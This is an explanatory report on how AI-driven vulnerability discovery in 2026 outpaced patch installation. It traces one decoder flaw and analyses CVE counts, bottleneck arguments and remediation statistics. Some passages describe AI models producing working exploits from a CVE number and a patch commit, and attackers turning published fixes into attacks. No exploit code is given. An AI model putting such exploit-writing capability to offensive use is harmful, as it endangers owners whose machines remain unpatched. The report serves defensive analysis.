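# When AI finds software vulnerabilities faster than their owners install fixes

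## From finding a flaw to closing it on every machine

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make the software do something its owner did not authorise, such as hand over data or run a stranger's code. The vendor (the company that writes the software, or the volunteers who maintain a free program) can remove the mistake with a patch, a change to the program. But a patch protects only the machines that have it, and most machines running the software belong to other people, from a household with one laptop to a bank with thousands of servers. For much of their software, these owners have to install each patch themselves. During 2026 AI systems made it much cheaper to find flaws, and the number entering the public record more than doubled. Finding a flaw is only the first of several steps, and different people carry out the others.

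### One flaw from discovery to repair

A flaw in Brotli that became public in October 2026 went through all of these steps. Brotli is a compression format from Google that shrinks web pages and other traffic. Malformed input could make its decoder, the code that unpacks the data, write past the end of a block of memory. An attacker who sent such input to a server could crash it, read parts of its memory or possibly run their own code on it.

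The flaw is CVE-2026-111497 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the international register of disclosed flaws. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* explains that each entry comes from a numbering authority, typically the product's vendor or a security research organisation.

**Discovery** is open to anyone: the vendor's staff, an attacker, an AI system, or an outside researcher seeking a bounty from the vendor. About 7,200 outside people and teams received credit for at least one flaw in 2024, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). The Brotli report came from Codex Security, an OpenAI tool (Rojas, 2026, *CISA sets November 10 deadline for high-severity Node.js flaw*). Outsiders seldom know when a flaw was discovered, because CVE records carry the date of publication. After the first discovery, a second party, possibly an attacker, may find the same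 flaw independently, which specialists call rediscovery.

**Validation** comes next. The finder, and then the vendor, reproduces the fault and checks whether an outsider could reach it. In Brotli's case, a program is exposed only if it unpacks Brotli data that someone else controls.

The vendor's time to fix a flaw starts when it receives the report. Many finders set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish the flaw whether or not a patch exists. If reports arrive faster than the vendor can handle them, a backlog forms. Owners can later have their own backlogs of patches to install.

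**Writing and testing the patch** is the vendor's work, and finished code can wait a long time for a release. OpenAI dates the fix in Brotli's source code to February 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Brotli Flaw Leaves Bundled Software Exposed Until Fixes Ship* (2026). The security release came on 21 October, so people ran versions with the flaw for about eight months after it had been fixed in the source code.

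**Release and disclosure** usually happen together. On 21 October, Google published corrected versions of Brotli, and Node.js, a widely used program for running JavaScript on servers, published corrected versions with its own copy of the decoder fixed. This began the installation lag, the time from a patch's release to its installation on a given machine. The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun, Python* (2026) pointed out that every program that includes the decoder has to update its copy separately. Microsoft's fix for .NET, its platform for building applications, arrived on 25 October, according to Security NEXT's *Google製「Brotliデコーダ」の脆弱性、幅広い環境に影響か* (2026), so even owners of .NET software who installed it immediately got their fix four days later than equally quick owners of Node.js.

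From this point the work passes to the owners, and there is little public record of it. Mosk notes that a vendor's fix does not show whether or when users installed it.

**Detection** is the stage where the owner works out which machines have the flaw. This is hard when the flawed code has been copied into other software. The Brotli decoder is small and easy to copy, so developers had put it into database engines, font renderers and, in the words of OpenSourceMalware's *CVE-2026-111497 Brotli Bug Reaches Far Beyond Node.js* (2026), "plenty of things nobody remembers adding". Updating Node.js, or the Brotli package that comes with Linux, leaves many of those copies unpatched. At this stage, owners count vulnerability instances, each of which is one vulnerability on one machine. A company with 400 servers affected by one CVE has 400 instances to close. Rojas reported that Akamai, a network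 security firm, found affected versions of Node.js on 61% of the networks it monitors, but this figure doesn't show how many instances there are.

**Installation** can take a single command, or it can be impossible because no patch exists for the version in use. Node.js issued patches only for the three release lines it still supports. Anyone running an older line has to move to a newer one first and make any changes their applications then need.

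**Verification** is the last step, and it is easy to skip. A machine can have the new files on its disk and still be running the flawed code. A program that is already running keeps the old decoder in memory until it restarts. A container, a sealed bundle of an application and everything it needs, keeps it until someone rebuilds and redeploys the container. The anonymous website *Broccoli2Shell* (2026) warned owners about both.

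US federal civilian agencies also have a separate deadline for applying some fixes. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets it when it adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws known to have been used in real attacks. CISA added the Brotli flaw on 27 October, with a deadline of 10 November. The catalogue exists because attackers never use most flaws. According to a count by the security firm VulnCheck, reported by CyberScoop, attackers had used 422 of the more than 40,000 vulnerabilities published in 2025, about 1%.

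Repair time can be measured from many starting points, so one repair can produce several valid but quite different figures. For example, the owner of an imaginary server might detect the Brotli flaw on 28 October and close it on 10 November.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation lag | Node.js patch released, 21 October | Patch installed, 10 November | 20 |
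| Time to remediate, from KEV listing | CISA lists the flaw, 27 October | Instance closed, 10 November | 14 |
| Time to remediate, from detection | Owner finds the flaw on the server, 28 October | Instance closed, 10 November | 13 |
| Time to exploit | Patch released, 21 October | First reported attack attempt, 26 October | 5 |
| Exploitable window | First reported attack attempt, 26 October | Instance closed, 10 November | at least 15 |

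Time to remediate should always be given with the event it is counted from. If an owner takes three months to notice a flaw and a day to fix it, the time to remediate is one day when counted from detection. The exploitable window is the period in which attackers can use the flaw and the machine is still vulnerable to it. The figure in the table is a minimum, because attackers may have been able to use the flaw before anyone recorded an attempt.

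### What a release gives to attackers

Vendors have to announce a flaw so that owners know to act on it, but attackers read the same announcement. Attackers can also compare the program before and after the patch, and the changed lines help them find the flaw. They still need an exploit, the code or input that takes advantage of the flaw, but once someone publishes a working one, others can copy it.

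That is roughly how the Brotli case went. A public demonstration appeared within a day, according to Sysdig's *Node2Shell (CVE-2026-111497)*. By 24 October researchers at the security firm Imperva had run their own code on one unpatched build of Node.js, though nobody had yet reported a real attack. Two days later the threat intelligence firm ELLIO recorded an attempted attack that combined code from public demonstrations with an original sequence of steps. The evidence of harm is thin. The observation is ELLIO's own, CISA has not said what it relied on, and Rojas found no named victim. But the case does show how little time owners had before strangers began attempting attacks. Mosk, citing earlier work by Bilge and Dumitras, writes that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude after disclosure.

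Keeping a flaw secret isn't a safe alternative, because an attacker may already know about it. Zero-day exploitation begins before a flaw is publicly disclosed, when owners have had zero days' notice. N-day exploitation, such as the attempt ELLIO recorded, begins afterwards. Definitions of "zero-day" vary, which matters when reading statistics. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was publicly available. Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, uses the word for any flaw that the software's developers did not know about, so "thousands of zero-days" in this sense can involve no attacks.

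An owner who cannot patch may still have a mitigation, a measure that makes the flaw harder to exploit without removing it. Envoy, a program that relays traffic between servers, is exposed to the Brotli flaw only if its owner has configured it to unpack Brotli data, so turning that function off would protect it until the patch is installed. The Node.js project published no such workaround.

### Who is able to close it

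How many people have to act to fix a flaw depends on who controls the running software. When a company runs a program on its own servers and customers use it over the internet, as with web-based email, the company can close the flaw for everyone by replacing the faulty code, and customers don't have to do anything. Software that updates itself asks almost as little of its users. Google sends new versions of its Chrome browser straight to users' computers, and users only have to restart the browser.

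Owners install and maintain some software themselves, such as the operating system on a company's servers, the program inside an office router, or a library that a developer copied into an application years ago. The vendor can publish a patch and urge owners to install it, but usually cannot install it for them.

Plenty of software falls in between. Upsun, which hosts other firms' applications, fixed much of the problem centrally by updating the standard system images on which those applications run, but customers had to find the rest. Upsun's *Node.js Brotli RCE and October 2026 security releases* told them what to check in their own projects, including what to do about the copies of Node.js bundled into images for PHP, Ruby, Java and Rust.

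### What changed in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws. Given a program and a brief instruction, the model searches the code for places that could break, tests its guesses, and reports what it finds with a working exploit. Mosk says this work used to take a skilled researcher weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models independently, found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could solve a year earlier. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

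Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also found a flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The maintainers have patched both. For many other findings, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew without revealing the details to attackers now.

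Anthropic held the model back from general release and gave it to selected defenders under the name Project Glasswing. The twelve launch partners included Anthropic itself. The others were the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Apple, Cisco, NVIDIA and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The partners were to search their own code and open-source code for vulnerabilities and fix those they found.

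On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. By then, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first group had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. OpenAI had opened a similar programme for trusted partners on 7 May. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a broader scheme, through which qualifying security professionals can apply for different levels of access.

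In *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, Loupia (2026) reported that VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck said researchers had found most of them with the help of AI. Epoch AI's newer count, which runs to 5 December, is 109,348 CVEs for 2026, compared with 47,801 for 2025. Most of the rise came in the second half of the year.

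| Period | New CVEs | Of which high or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly average, 2025 | 3,983 | 1,634 |
| January 2026 | 4,275 | 2,035 |
| April 2026 | 5,649 | 2,561 |
| July 2026 | 9,756 | 5,421 |
| October 2026 | 17,001 | 8,492 |
| November 2026 | 17,223 | 7,995 |

The serious categories grew at least as fast as the total, so trivial flaws cannot account for the increase. Severity is scored from 0 to 10, usually by the authority that assigned the CVE, which is often the vendor. Counts also jumped at individual vendors. Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in July 2026, up from 309 a year earlier, and Microsoft disclosed 642, nearly five times its July 2025 figure, according to Olivier (2026), in *L'IA débusque deux fois plus de failles de sécurité que l'an dernier*.

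Forecasters had not expected this much growth. In February, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, gave a median estimate of 59,427 CVEs for 2026 and a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). At November's pace, the actual total will pass the top of that interval around 20 December.

CVE counts are still only a rough measure of how many flaws are found, because some entries duplicate others and many flaws never receive one. VulnDB, a commercial database, recorded 44,146 distinct vulnerabilities in 2025, when more than 48,000 CVEs were published, and it lists over 116,000 flaws from all years that have no CVE, according to jericho.blog's *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (2026). Changes in recording practices also affect the counts. After the Linux project became a CVE numbering authority in February 2024, it began assigning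 CVEs to thousands of routine bug fixes, which raised the totals without any matching rise in discovery.

Mosk's comparison makes it unlikely that the growth of 2026 was just a continuation of earlier growth, at least for the early months. Disclosures by the Glasswing firms nearly doubled in March, when launch partners already had the model, and by June they exceeded four times their 2025 average. Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude, showed no comparable increase. A general change in record-keeping would probably have raised disclosures in both groups. The comparison is weaker evidence about the autumn, when the monthly totals were highest and many more organisations had capable models.

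## The argument that installation limits what discovery can achieve

If owners go on installing patches at the old pace, doubling the number of discoveries may do little for them. It may even hurt, since attackers learn about the flaws too. Several writers have made parts of this argument, often with different steps of the repair process in mind. Put together, it has five premises:

1. AI raises the rate at which people find flaws.
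2. A flaw on a machine is harmless only once the owner has installed the fix.
3. Installation does not speed up when discovery does.
4. Disclosing a flaw, or releasing its patch, helps attackers to use it.
5. Attackers act on that help before many owners have installed the patch.

The first three premises support a weak conclusion, that extra discovery adds little protection. The strong conclusion, that extra discovery makes owners less safe than they would have been without it, requires all five. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, because reports that defenders don't act on do owners no harm if attackers ignore them too. The strong conclusion also depends on how many of these flaws attackers would have found anyway, which is partly why Eric Rescorla questioned in 2004 whether finding bugs is a good idea.

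### How well the premises hold

The first premise has the best support. The number of CVE records more than doubled in 2026, and Mosk found that the average Glasswing firm's monthly count of published flaws found by its own staff rose from about 4 to 32. The premise also doesn't depend on Anthropic's account of its own model. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of findings after five months and found many discrepancies, but still considered AI tools very valuable for discovery. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, even more people can already find flaws easily.

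Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University gave some evidence for this at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. His team searched the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where Mythos had reportedly found 479 flaws. Older GPT models found about 300. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* reports that three GPT models found about 600 with workflows similar to those used with Mythos, and about 1,000 after the team trained them on the properties of known flaws. By then the team was finding flaws faster than it could write them up with proposed fixes.

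The second premise is too strong, because a mitigation can protect an unpatched machine. Doug Britton of RunSafe Security argues in Federal News Network's *AI is about to overwhelm cyber defenses for one simple reason* that owners should block whole classes of flaw while they wait for fixes. Britton's company sells this kind of protection, but the point is sound. About 70% of Microsoft's CVEs have come from memory-handling mistakes, so a defence against that class alone could cover many flaws. Owners also have nothing to install when a vendor finds a flaw before releasing the code, or when the vendor runs the software itself. The argument therefore applies mainly to software that owners already run and maintain themselves.

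Testing the third premise requires data on how many machines remain unpatched each day after a release, and on whether those numbers changed as disclosures rose. But "does not speed up" can mean either that each patch still takes as long as before or that owners still install the same number of patches in total, and the weak conclusion depends on which is true.

The evidence for the fourth premise concerns how easily attackers can turn a published fix into an attack. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the model a CVE number and the identifier of the code change that fixed the flaw, and it wrote working exploits without further help. They say this used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks per flaw. Mosk's figures also support the premise. When disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose, the number of their flaws with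 public exploit code rose roughly in proportion, by about two thirds.

The fifth premise requires comparing the time to exploit with the installation lag. Counts of real attacks show whether the difference matters in practice, and so far they give the strong conclusion little support. Both before and after Glasswing's launch, its firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers used within three months. This estimate rules out a doubling of attacks but is too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise. It also covers only flaws published up to May 2026, before the steepest growth in disclosures.

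### What makes a step the binding constraint

People who call installation "the bottleneck" are claiming that it is the binding constraint, meaning that improving it would improve the final result and improving the other steps would not. One can test this by improving one step at a time, holding the others fixed, and seeing whether the result changes.

Imagine a vendor that receives 100 reports of real flaws a month. Its staff can validate 80 reports and produce 60 patches. Half the machines that run its software install each patch within a month of its release. The smallest of the three numbers sets how many patches come out, and the share of machines updated then multiplies it:

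min(100, 80, 60) × 0.5 = 30

The result is 30 fleet-wide fixes, meaning that owners have closed as many instances as if they had installed 30 patches on every machine.

| Change | Patches released | Machines updated within a month | Fleet-wide fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Discovery doubles to 200 reports | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Validation capacity doubles to 160 | 60 | 50% | 30 |
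| Fixing capacity doubles to 120 | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| Installation rises to 75% | 60 | 75% | 45 |

Doubling discovery achieves nothing here, as the weak conclusion predicts, but the cause is the vendor's fixing capacity rather than installation. The vendor can fix only 60 flaws, so the extra reports never become patches. Doubling that capacity gives only 40 fleet-wide fixes, not 60, because the staff can validate only 80 reports.

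Raising installation to 75% helps more than any other change in the table, but installation does not cap the result in this example. If the vendor releases more patches, owners install more patches, although slow installation halves the value of each new patch within the month. Since better fixing and better installation each raise the result, neither is a binding constraint in the strict sense.

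Installation does become a limit if the owners run out of labour. Suppose they have 1,000 machines and enough staff for 30,000 installations a month. The vendor's 60 patches require 60,000 installations, so the owners complete half of them. If the vendor produces 80 patches, the owners still complete 30,000 installations, and the average patch reaches only 37.5% of machines. More discovery, validation or fixing would not increase the number of installations. Enough extra staff for 45,000 installations would raise the total from the equivalent of 30 patches installed on every machine to 45.

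### Capacity and delay

The two versions of the example differ in whether limited capacity or long delay makes installation slow. Capacity is how many fixes a stage can handle in a given period, and delay is how long each fix takes to get through it. A stage can have a long delay and plenty of capacity, like a ship that takes a month to cross an ocean but has room for all the cargo.

If installation only delays fixes, owners eventually benefit from extra discovery. Suppose that in each month after a release, half of the machines still without the patch install it. A patch then reaches half the machines in its first month, a quarter in its second and an eighth in its third. In the long run, the owners' monthly total is 30 fleet-wide fixes from the newest patches, 15 from last month's, 7.5 from the month before, and so on. These add up to 60, the number the vendor releases each month, so the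 owners install everything the vendor releases, but late.

The delay is harmful because it leaves flaws open. At the end of each month, machines have an average of 60 open flaws each. If three quarters of the remaining machines updated each month instead of half, owners would still close an average of 60 flaws per machine each month, but the average number left open would fall to 20. If the vendor instead released 80 patches a month and installation kept its original pace, owners would close 80 a month and have 80 open. So with a pure delay, more discovery increases exposure at first but adds protection later, provided the vendor can fix what it finds. This means the weak conclusion fails in the long run, though the strong one could still be true for a time.

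*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) treats installation as a delay of this kind, with half the machines patched after about 100 days. For flaws disclosed before a patch existed, it multiplies the share of machines still unpatched by the chance that someone had written an exploit. The resulting exploitable share peaked at 41% after 55 days and was still 8.5% after a year. Removing the time needed to write the patch made only a small difference, while making installation five times faster, so that half the machines were patched in about 20 days, shortened the exposure much more. This strongly supports speeding up installation, but the model puts no limit on how many patches owners can handle, so it can't show whether they could keep up with a surge in disclosures. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) instead models repair as a capacity, so the backlog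 grows whenever usable findings arrive faster than staff can close them.

Some data from owners does suggest a capacity limit. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) combines two findings about flaws in the KEV catalogue. Verizon's annual breach report found that owners fully fixed 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. Qualys, a security firm that contributed to the report, found that the median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days while the number of instances grew by 78%, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. That median covers only the instances that teams closed. Teams seem to have worked as quickly as before on the instances they got to, but to have reached a smaller share of the total. A labour shortage would produce this pattern, although the added instances may also have been on machines that are harder to patch.

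Other evidence is less clear. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a 2024 survey of 150 industrial organisations by TXOne Networks, a security firm. In that survey, 48% of respondents named limited staff or expertise as a top barrier to patching, and 47% named worry about downtime. More staff would ease a labour shortage, but would do much less for a plant that can stop its machines only once a quarter.

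The work of installing patches also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of flaws. Microsoft releases most of its fixes in a monthly batch, and installing one update with 80 fixes takes an owner about as much work as installing one with 60. A shortage of labour matters more when the fixes are spread over many products that each need separate testing. Installation is therefore probably a binding constraint for some owners and only a delay for others. The weak conclusion is much more convincing for owners who are short of labour.

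### Who thinks the limit is where

Many writers now agree that the slow step comes after discovery, but they disagree about which step it is. The credit rating agency Moody's comes closest to arguing that it is owners installing fixes. In a report summarised in Sivesind's *The AI Asymmetry* (2026), Moody's warns that security teams cannot keep up with the volume of new flaws, that many flaws stay open for long periods, and that patching speed varies a lot between sectors. It recommends catching more mistakes while developers are still writing the code.

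Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that the limit lies mainly with the people who maintain the software. "Bugonomics" is their word for the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws. In their example, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports about its Firefox browser, 22 of which turned out to describe vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 described real bugs, so Mozilla's work was largely to decide which bugs mattered for security. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that checking 112 reports would cost between $5,600 and $56,000, assuming each report takes half an hour to two hours at $100 to $250 an hour. These are not Mozilla's actual costs, but they illustrate how checking can cost as much as running the model. Members of a volunteer project would have to do this checking in their spare time.

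Sistany argues that the limit is the vendor's decision to release a product with known flaws still in it. Some research systems already produce plausible patches for more than 80% of the flaws in their test sets. But cheaper patch writing may not help much, in Sistany's view, because most of the cost lies in checking what a change might break, adapting it to older versions, scheduling releases and getting customers to upgrade. Sistany concedes that no published breakdown of costs shows whether this is true.

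If vendors can't fix flaws as fast as they are found, extra discovery doesn't produce extra patches. Owners would still gain by installing existing patches faster, but even instant installation could not close a flaw the vendor hadn't fixed. Evidence from large vendors is mixed. Firefox 150 included Mozilla's fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, so a well-equipped vendor can handle a sudden rise in discoveries. Mosk found that the Glasswing firms fixed flaws reported by outsiders about as fast as before, and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But this covers only flaws that the firms later disclosed. Mosk's estimates imply only about 470 extra disclosures a month, far fewer than the 10,000 or more serious flaws that Glasswing's partners found in about a month, so a backlog of unfixed flaws may have built up out of public view.

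Anthropic accepts that there is a bottleneck but expects software to end up safer. Anthropic wrote in its May update that the limit on progress had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Some maintainers had asked it to slow its reports down. Of the 530 serious flaws it had reported in open-source software, 75 had been patched, a share so low that Schneier was suspicious of the data. Anthropic had already said the share was low because most of the reports were still within the usual 90-day deadline, its count probably missed some fixes, and the people doing the repairs were overloaded. It described the period of fast discovery and slow patching as risky but temporary.

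Carlini and colleagues support this optimism with a precedent. When security researchers began to use fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of malformed inputs to make it fail, people worried that attackers would benefit. Attackers did use them, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect that, after a "fraught" transition, developers will likewise use language models to remove flaws before release.

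Tony Anscombe of the security firm ESET made another case for optimism after Black Hat, suggesting that AI might finish checking all the software written over the past 30 years, which human researchers could never have done. If developers also check new code before they release it, discoveries should peak and then decline, though Anscombe acknowledged that this optimism might be misplaced.

The supply of undiscovered flaws must run out eventually, but Lohn and Jackson give a reason to think this could take a very long time. They model the rate of discovery in a piece of software as R = C × t^(−α), where R is the number of flaws found per week, C is the number found in the first week, t is the number of weeks, and α measures how quickly new flaws become harder to find. For simple fuzzers, α was between 2 and 4, so discoveries fall to almost none within months. For people in bug bounty programmes,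 it was about 0.4. At that value, a group that starts at 6 flaws a week would still find about 1.2 a week after a year and 0.5 a week after ten years.

Nobody yet knows which pattern AI systems follow. They are much faster than people, so they would exhaust a given stock of vulnerabilities sooner. But the Arizona team's count more than tripled when it improved its methods on the same kernel, which suggests that a search can appear finished when it has only reached the limit of its current method. New code also adds vulnerabilities, as is explicit in Faghani's model, so Anscombe's peak depends on developers removing flaws before release at least as fast as they create them.

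Even if vendors did work through the whole back catalogue, owners would still have to install the results.

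## How long owners take to install fixes

Most of the evidence on installation comes from companies that sell vulnerability scanners. A scanner repeatedly checks a customer's machines for known flaws and records the day it first detects each one and the day it no longer finds it. The time to remediate is the time between those two dates. But at any moment millions of detected flaws are still unfixed and have no second date, and the published figures depend heavily on how the analyst treats them.

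### Flaws with no closing date

Suppose a company has ten servers with the same flaw. It patches five of them, on days 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the other five are still unpatched on day 60. The median time to remediate, calculated that day over the patched servers only, is six days, even though half the servers have been open for two months. If the company then patched the other five on day 61, the median would rise to 35.5 days, even though the company would be more secure.

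Survival analysis avoids this by keeping the open cases in the calculation. Medical researchers use it for trials that end while some patients are still alive, when they know only that those patients lived at least that long. In patching, a flaw survives until the owner installs the fix. The survival curve S(t) is the share of instances still open t days after a starting event. In the example, it falls to 0.5 on day 10 and stays there until day 60, which makes the neglected half visible.

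The calculation is harder when some instances have been under observation for longer than others. A flaw that a scanner first detected last week provides no information about day 60. The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, takes each day on which something closed and multiplies together the shares that stayed open:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … for every closing day up to t

Here n is the number of instances open and still under observation just before that day, and d is the number that close that day. The flaw found last week counts toward n for its first seven days and then drops out, so the analyst doesn't have to guess whether anyone fixed it later.

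Analysts usually measure from the day the scanner detects the flaw or the day CISA adds it to the KEV catalogue, rather than from the day the patch came out. CISA sometimes lists a flaw years after its patch. The figures below are therefore only a rough guide to how long owners take to install a fix.

### Verizon's figures

The best-known figures are in the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, an American telecoms company, which pools data from almost a hundred contributors. The share of KEV vulnerabilities that organisations fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The patching data cover more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. The median organisation had 16 KEV vulnerabilities to deal with, up from 11.

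The 26% is less alarming because owners had partially remediated another 58% of the vulnerabilities, as CPO Magazine pointed out, and had left only 16% untouched. The "partial" category suggests that each case is one CVE in one organisation, and that the case closes only when every affected machine has its fix. If so, a hospital that had patched 499 of its 500 laptops would count as partially remediated.

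Figures from the previous year's edition fit this reading. GreyNoise (2025), a firm that monitors attack traffic on the internet, reported that organisations had fully fixed 54% of KEV flaws in edge devices, compared with 38% of KEV flaws of all kinds. Edge devices are the firewalls and remote-access gateways where a company's network meets the internet. Yet nearly a third of the edge flaws were entirely unfixed. An owner with a single firewall either patches it or doesn't, and companies usually have few edge devices, so there is little room for a partial result.

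The same summary raises a doubt about the rise from 32 days to 43. GreyNoise gave 32 days as the median for edge devices only, and 38 days for all KEV flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon's DBIR Reveals 34% Jump in Vulnerability Exploitation* also paired the 32 days with the 54% for edge devices. If the new figure covers all KEV flaws, the comparable rise is from 38 days to 43, or 13% instead of 34%. Verizon may have recalculated the older number, since its 2026 summary gives 32 days as the previous year's result and doesn't mention edge devices. The claim of "almost two weeks longer" is uncertain until someone explains the difference, but the fall from 38% to 26% doesn't have this problem.

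The 43-day median also covers only the cases that owners fully fixed, about a quarter of the total. Owners had not fully fixed the rest when the observation ended, and including those cases would make the median longer, possibly much longer.

### The survival curve

Verizon worked with Qualys, which sells scanning and patching software, on an analysis that includes cases still open. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) gives the fuller version. It uses 1.01 billion records, each covering one instance of a vulnerability in the KEV catalogue. Each year in the data runs from November to October. The analysis measures time from the day CISA listed the flaw, and it counts instances closed before then as closed on day 0.

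| | Year to Oct 2022 | Year to Oct 2023 | Year to Oct 2024 | Year to Oct 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instances in total | 68.7 million | 120.8 million | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Still open at day 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| Day 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Day 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| Day 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| Day 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

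Owners did best in 2024, when 27% of instances were still open at day 28. In 2025 that share rose to 35%, and the curve returned to roughly where it had been in 2023. Because there were also far more instances in 2025, the number open at day 28 rose from about 80 million to 184 million.

Owners closed a smaller share of vulnerabilities within the first week in 2025 than in 2022, but the share still open after a year halved. Qualys warns against relying on the 2022 figures, because the KEV catalogue was still new to organisations that year.

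About 47 million instances, or 9%, were still open at the end of the 2025 curve. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026), who leads threat research at Qualys, argues that there is no near-term prospect of closing them because the open share has almost stopped falling. It fell by only 0.7 percentage points between day 280 and day 364, compared with 1.3 points a year earlier.

The dates make this hard to establish. Qualys published the analysis in May 2026, so it can't have followed any flaw that CISA listed after late May 2025 for 364 days. That excludes the last five months of listings. Qualys acknowledges the problem and expects it to make the tail look slightly better than it is. It could also make the tail look flatter, because there hadn't been time for late closures of recently listed flaws. Some of the 47 million instances are surely on machines that nobody will ever patch,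 but the data don't yet show how many. The figures for day 28 and day 91 are more reliable, because even the last flaws of the year had been listed for that long.

The growth in volume is also hard to interpret. Instances rose 7.7-fold in four years, and Qualys explains the rise in two ways. In the main text, it attributes the growth in closed instances to more vulnerabilities and to "broader organizational coverage", which would include new customers and customers who scan more of their machines. In the appendix, written later, it attributes most of the growth to more open flaws per organisation and describes the rise in the number of organisations as modest. Without a count of customers for each year, an outsider can't separate the effect of more customers from that of more flaws per customer.

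Verizon found that the median organisation had 45% more KEV vulnerabilities to fix in the latest year than the year before, while Qualys counted 78% more instances. A median and a total aren't strictly comparable, but a good part of the increase in instances seems to have come from organisations having more vulnerabilities to fix, and the rest from more machines per vulnerability or more organisations in the data.

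Qualys also publishes a second series, which covers only critical KEV vulnerabilities and uses calendar years. In 2025, 85% of those instances were open when CISA listed the flaw. A week later 63% were still open, up from 56% in 2022, and by day 90 the share had fallen to 12%. On the curve for all KEV flaws it was still 20.6% at day 91, so owners seem to close the critical ones faster. Combining the day 28 figure for all KEV flaws (35%) with the day 90 figure for critical ones (12%) would therefore greatly overstate how much owners get done in the second and third months.

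### Nine days, 21 days and 43 days

News stories about these publications have given the typical repair time as nine days, three weeks or six weeks, and all three figures can be correct.

| Figure | What it describes | Flaws covered | Clock starts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | Median closed instance | All KEV | Detection | Qualys |
| 13 days | Median closed instance | All KEV | KEV listing | Qualys |
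| 21 days | Average time to close | Critical KEV | KEV listing | Qualys |
| 24 days | Average closed instance | All KEV | Detection | Qualys |
| 43 days | Median full fix across an organisation | KEV | Detection | Verizon |

Averages are higher than medians here because a few very slow repairs raise them. The average repair time of 21 days is a poor guide to when the work is done, since a third of the critical instances were still open on day 21.

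The larger gap, between nine days and 43, exists mainly because the first figure measures the time to patch one instance of a flaw and the second measures the time to patch them all. A company with 100 affected laptops might patch the fiftieth on day 9 and the hundredth on day 43, so its median instance would take nine days and its full fix 43. Large companies also contribute thousands of instances to the nine-day median, many on machines that a central tool updates, whereas Verizon's measure appears to give a flaw at a small firm as much weight as one at a bank.

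This also explains how owners could close 91% of instances in 2025 but fully fix only 26% of vulnerabilities. If each affected machine had a 91% chance of being patched, independently of the others, a company with 14 such machines would patch all of them about 27% of the time, since 0.91¹⁴ ≈ 0.27. With 50 machines, it would patch all of them less than 1% of the time. In practice, failures cluster in badly run companies and on neglected machines, so complete fixes are more common than they would be if failures were independent, but a company that patches most of its affected machines may still rarely patch all of them.

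Machines that remain unpatched can matter a great deal to a defender, because an attacker may need only one of them to get into a network. The share of instances still unpatched is the better measure for estimating how many machines a new worm could infect.

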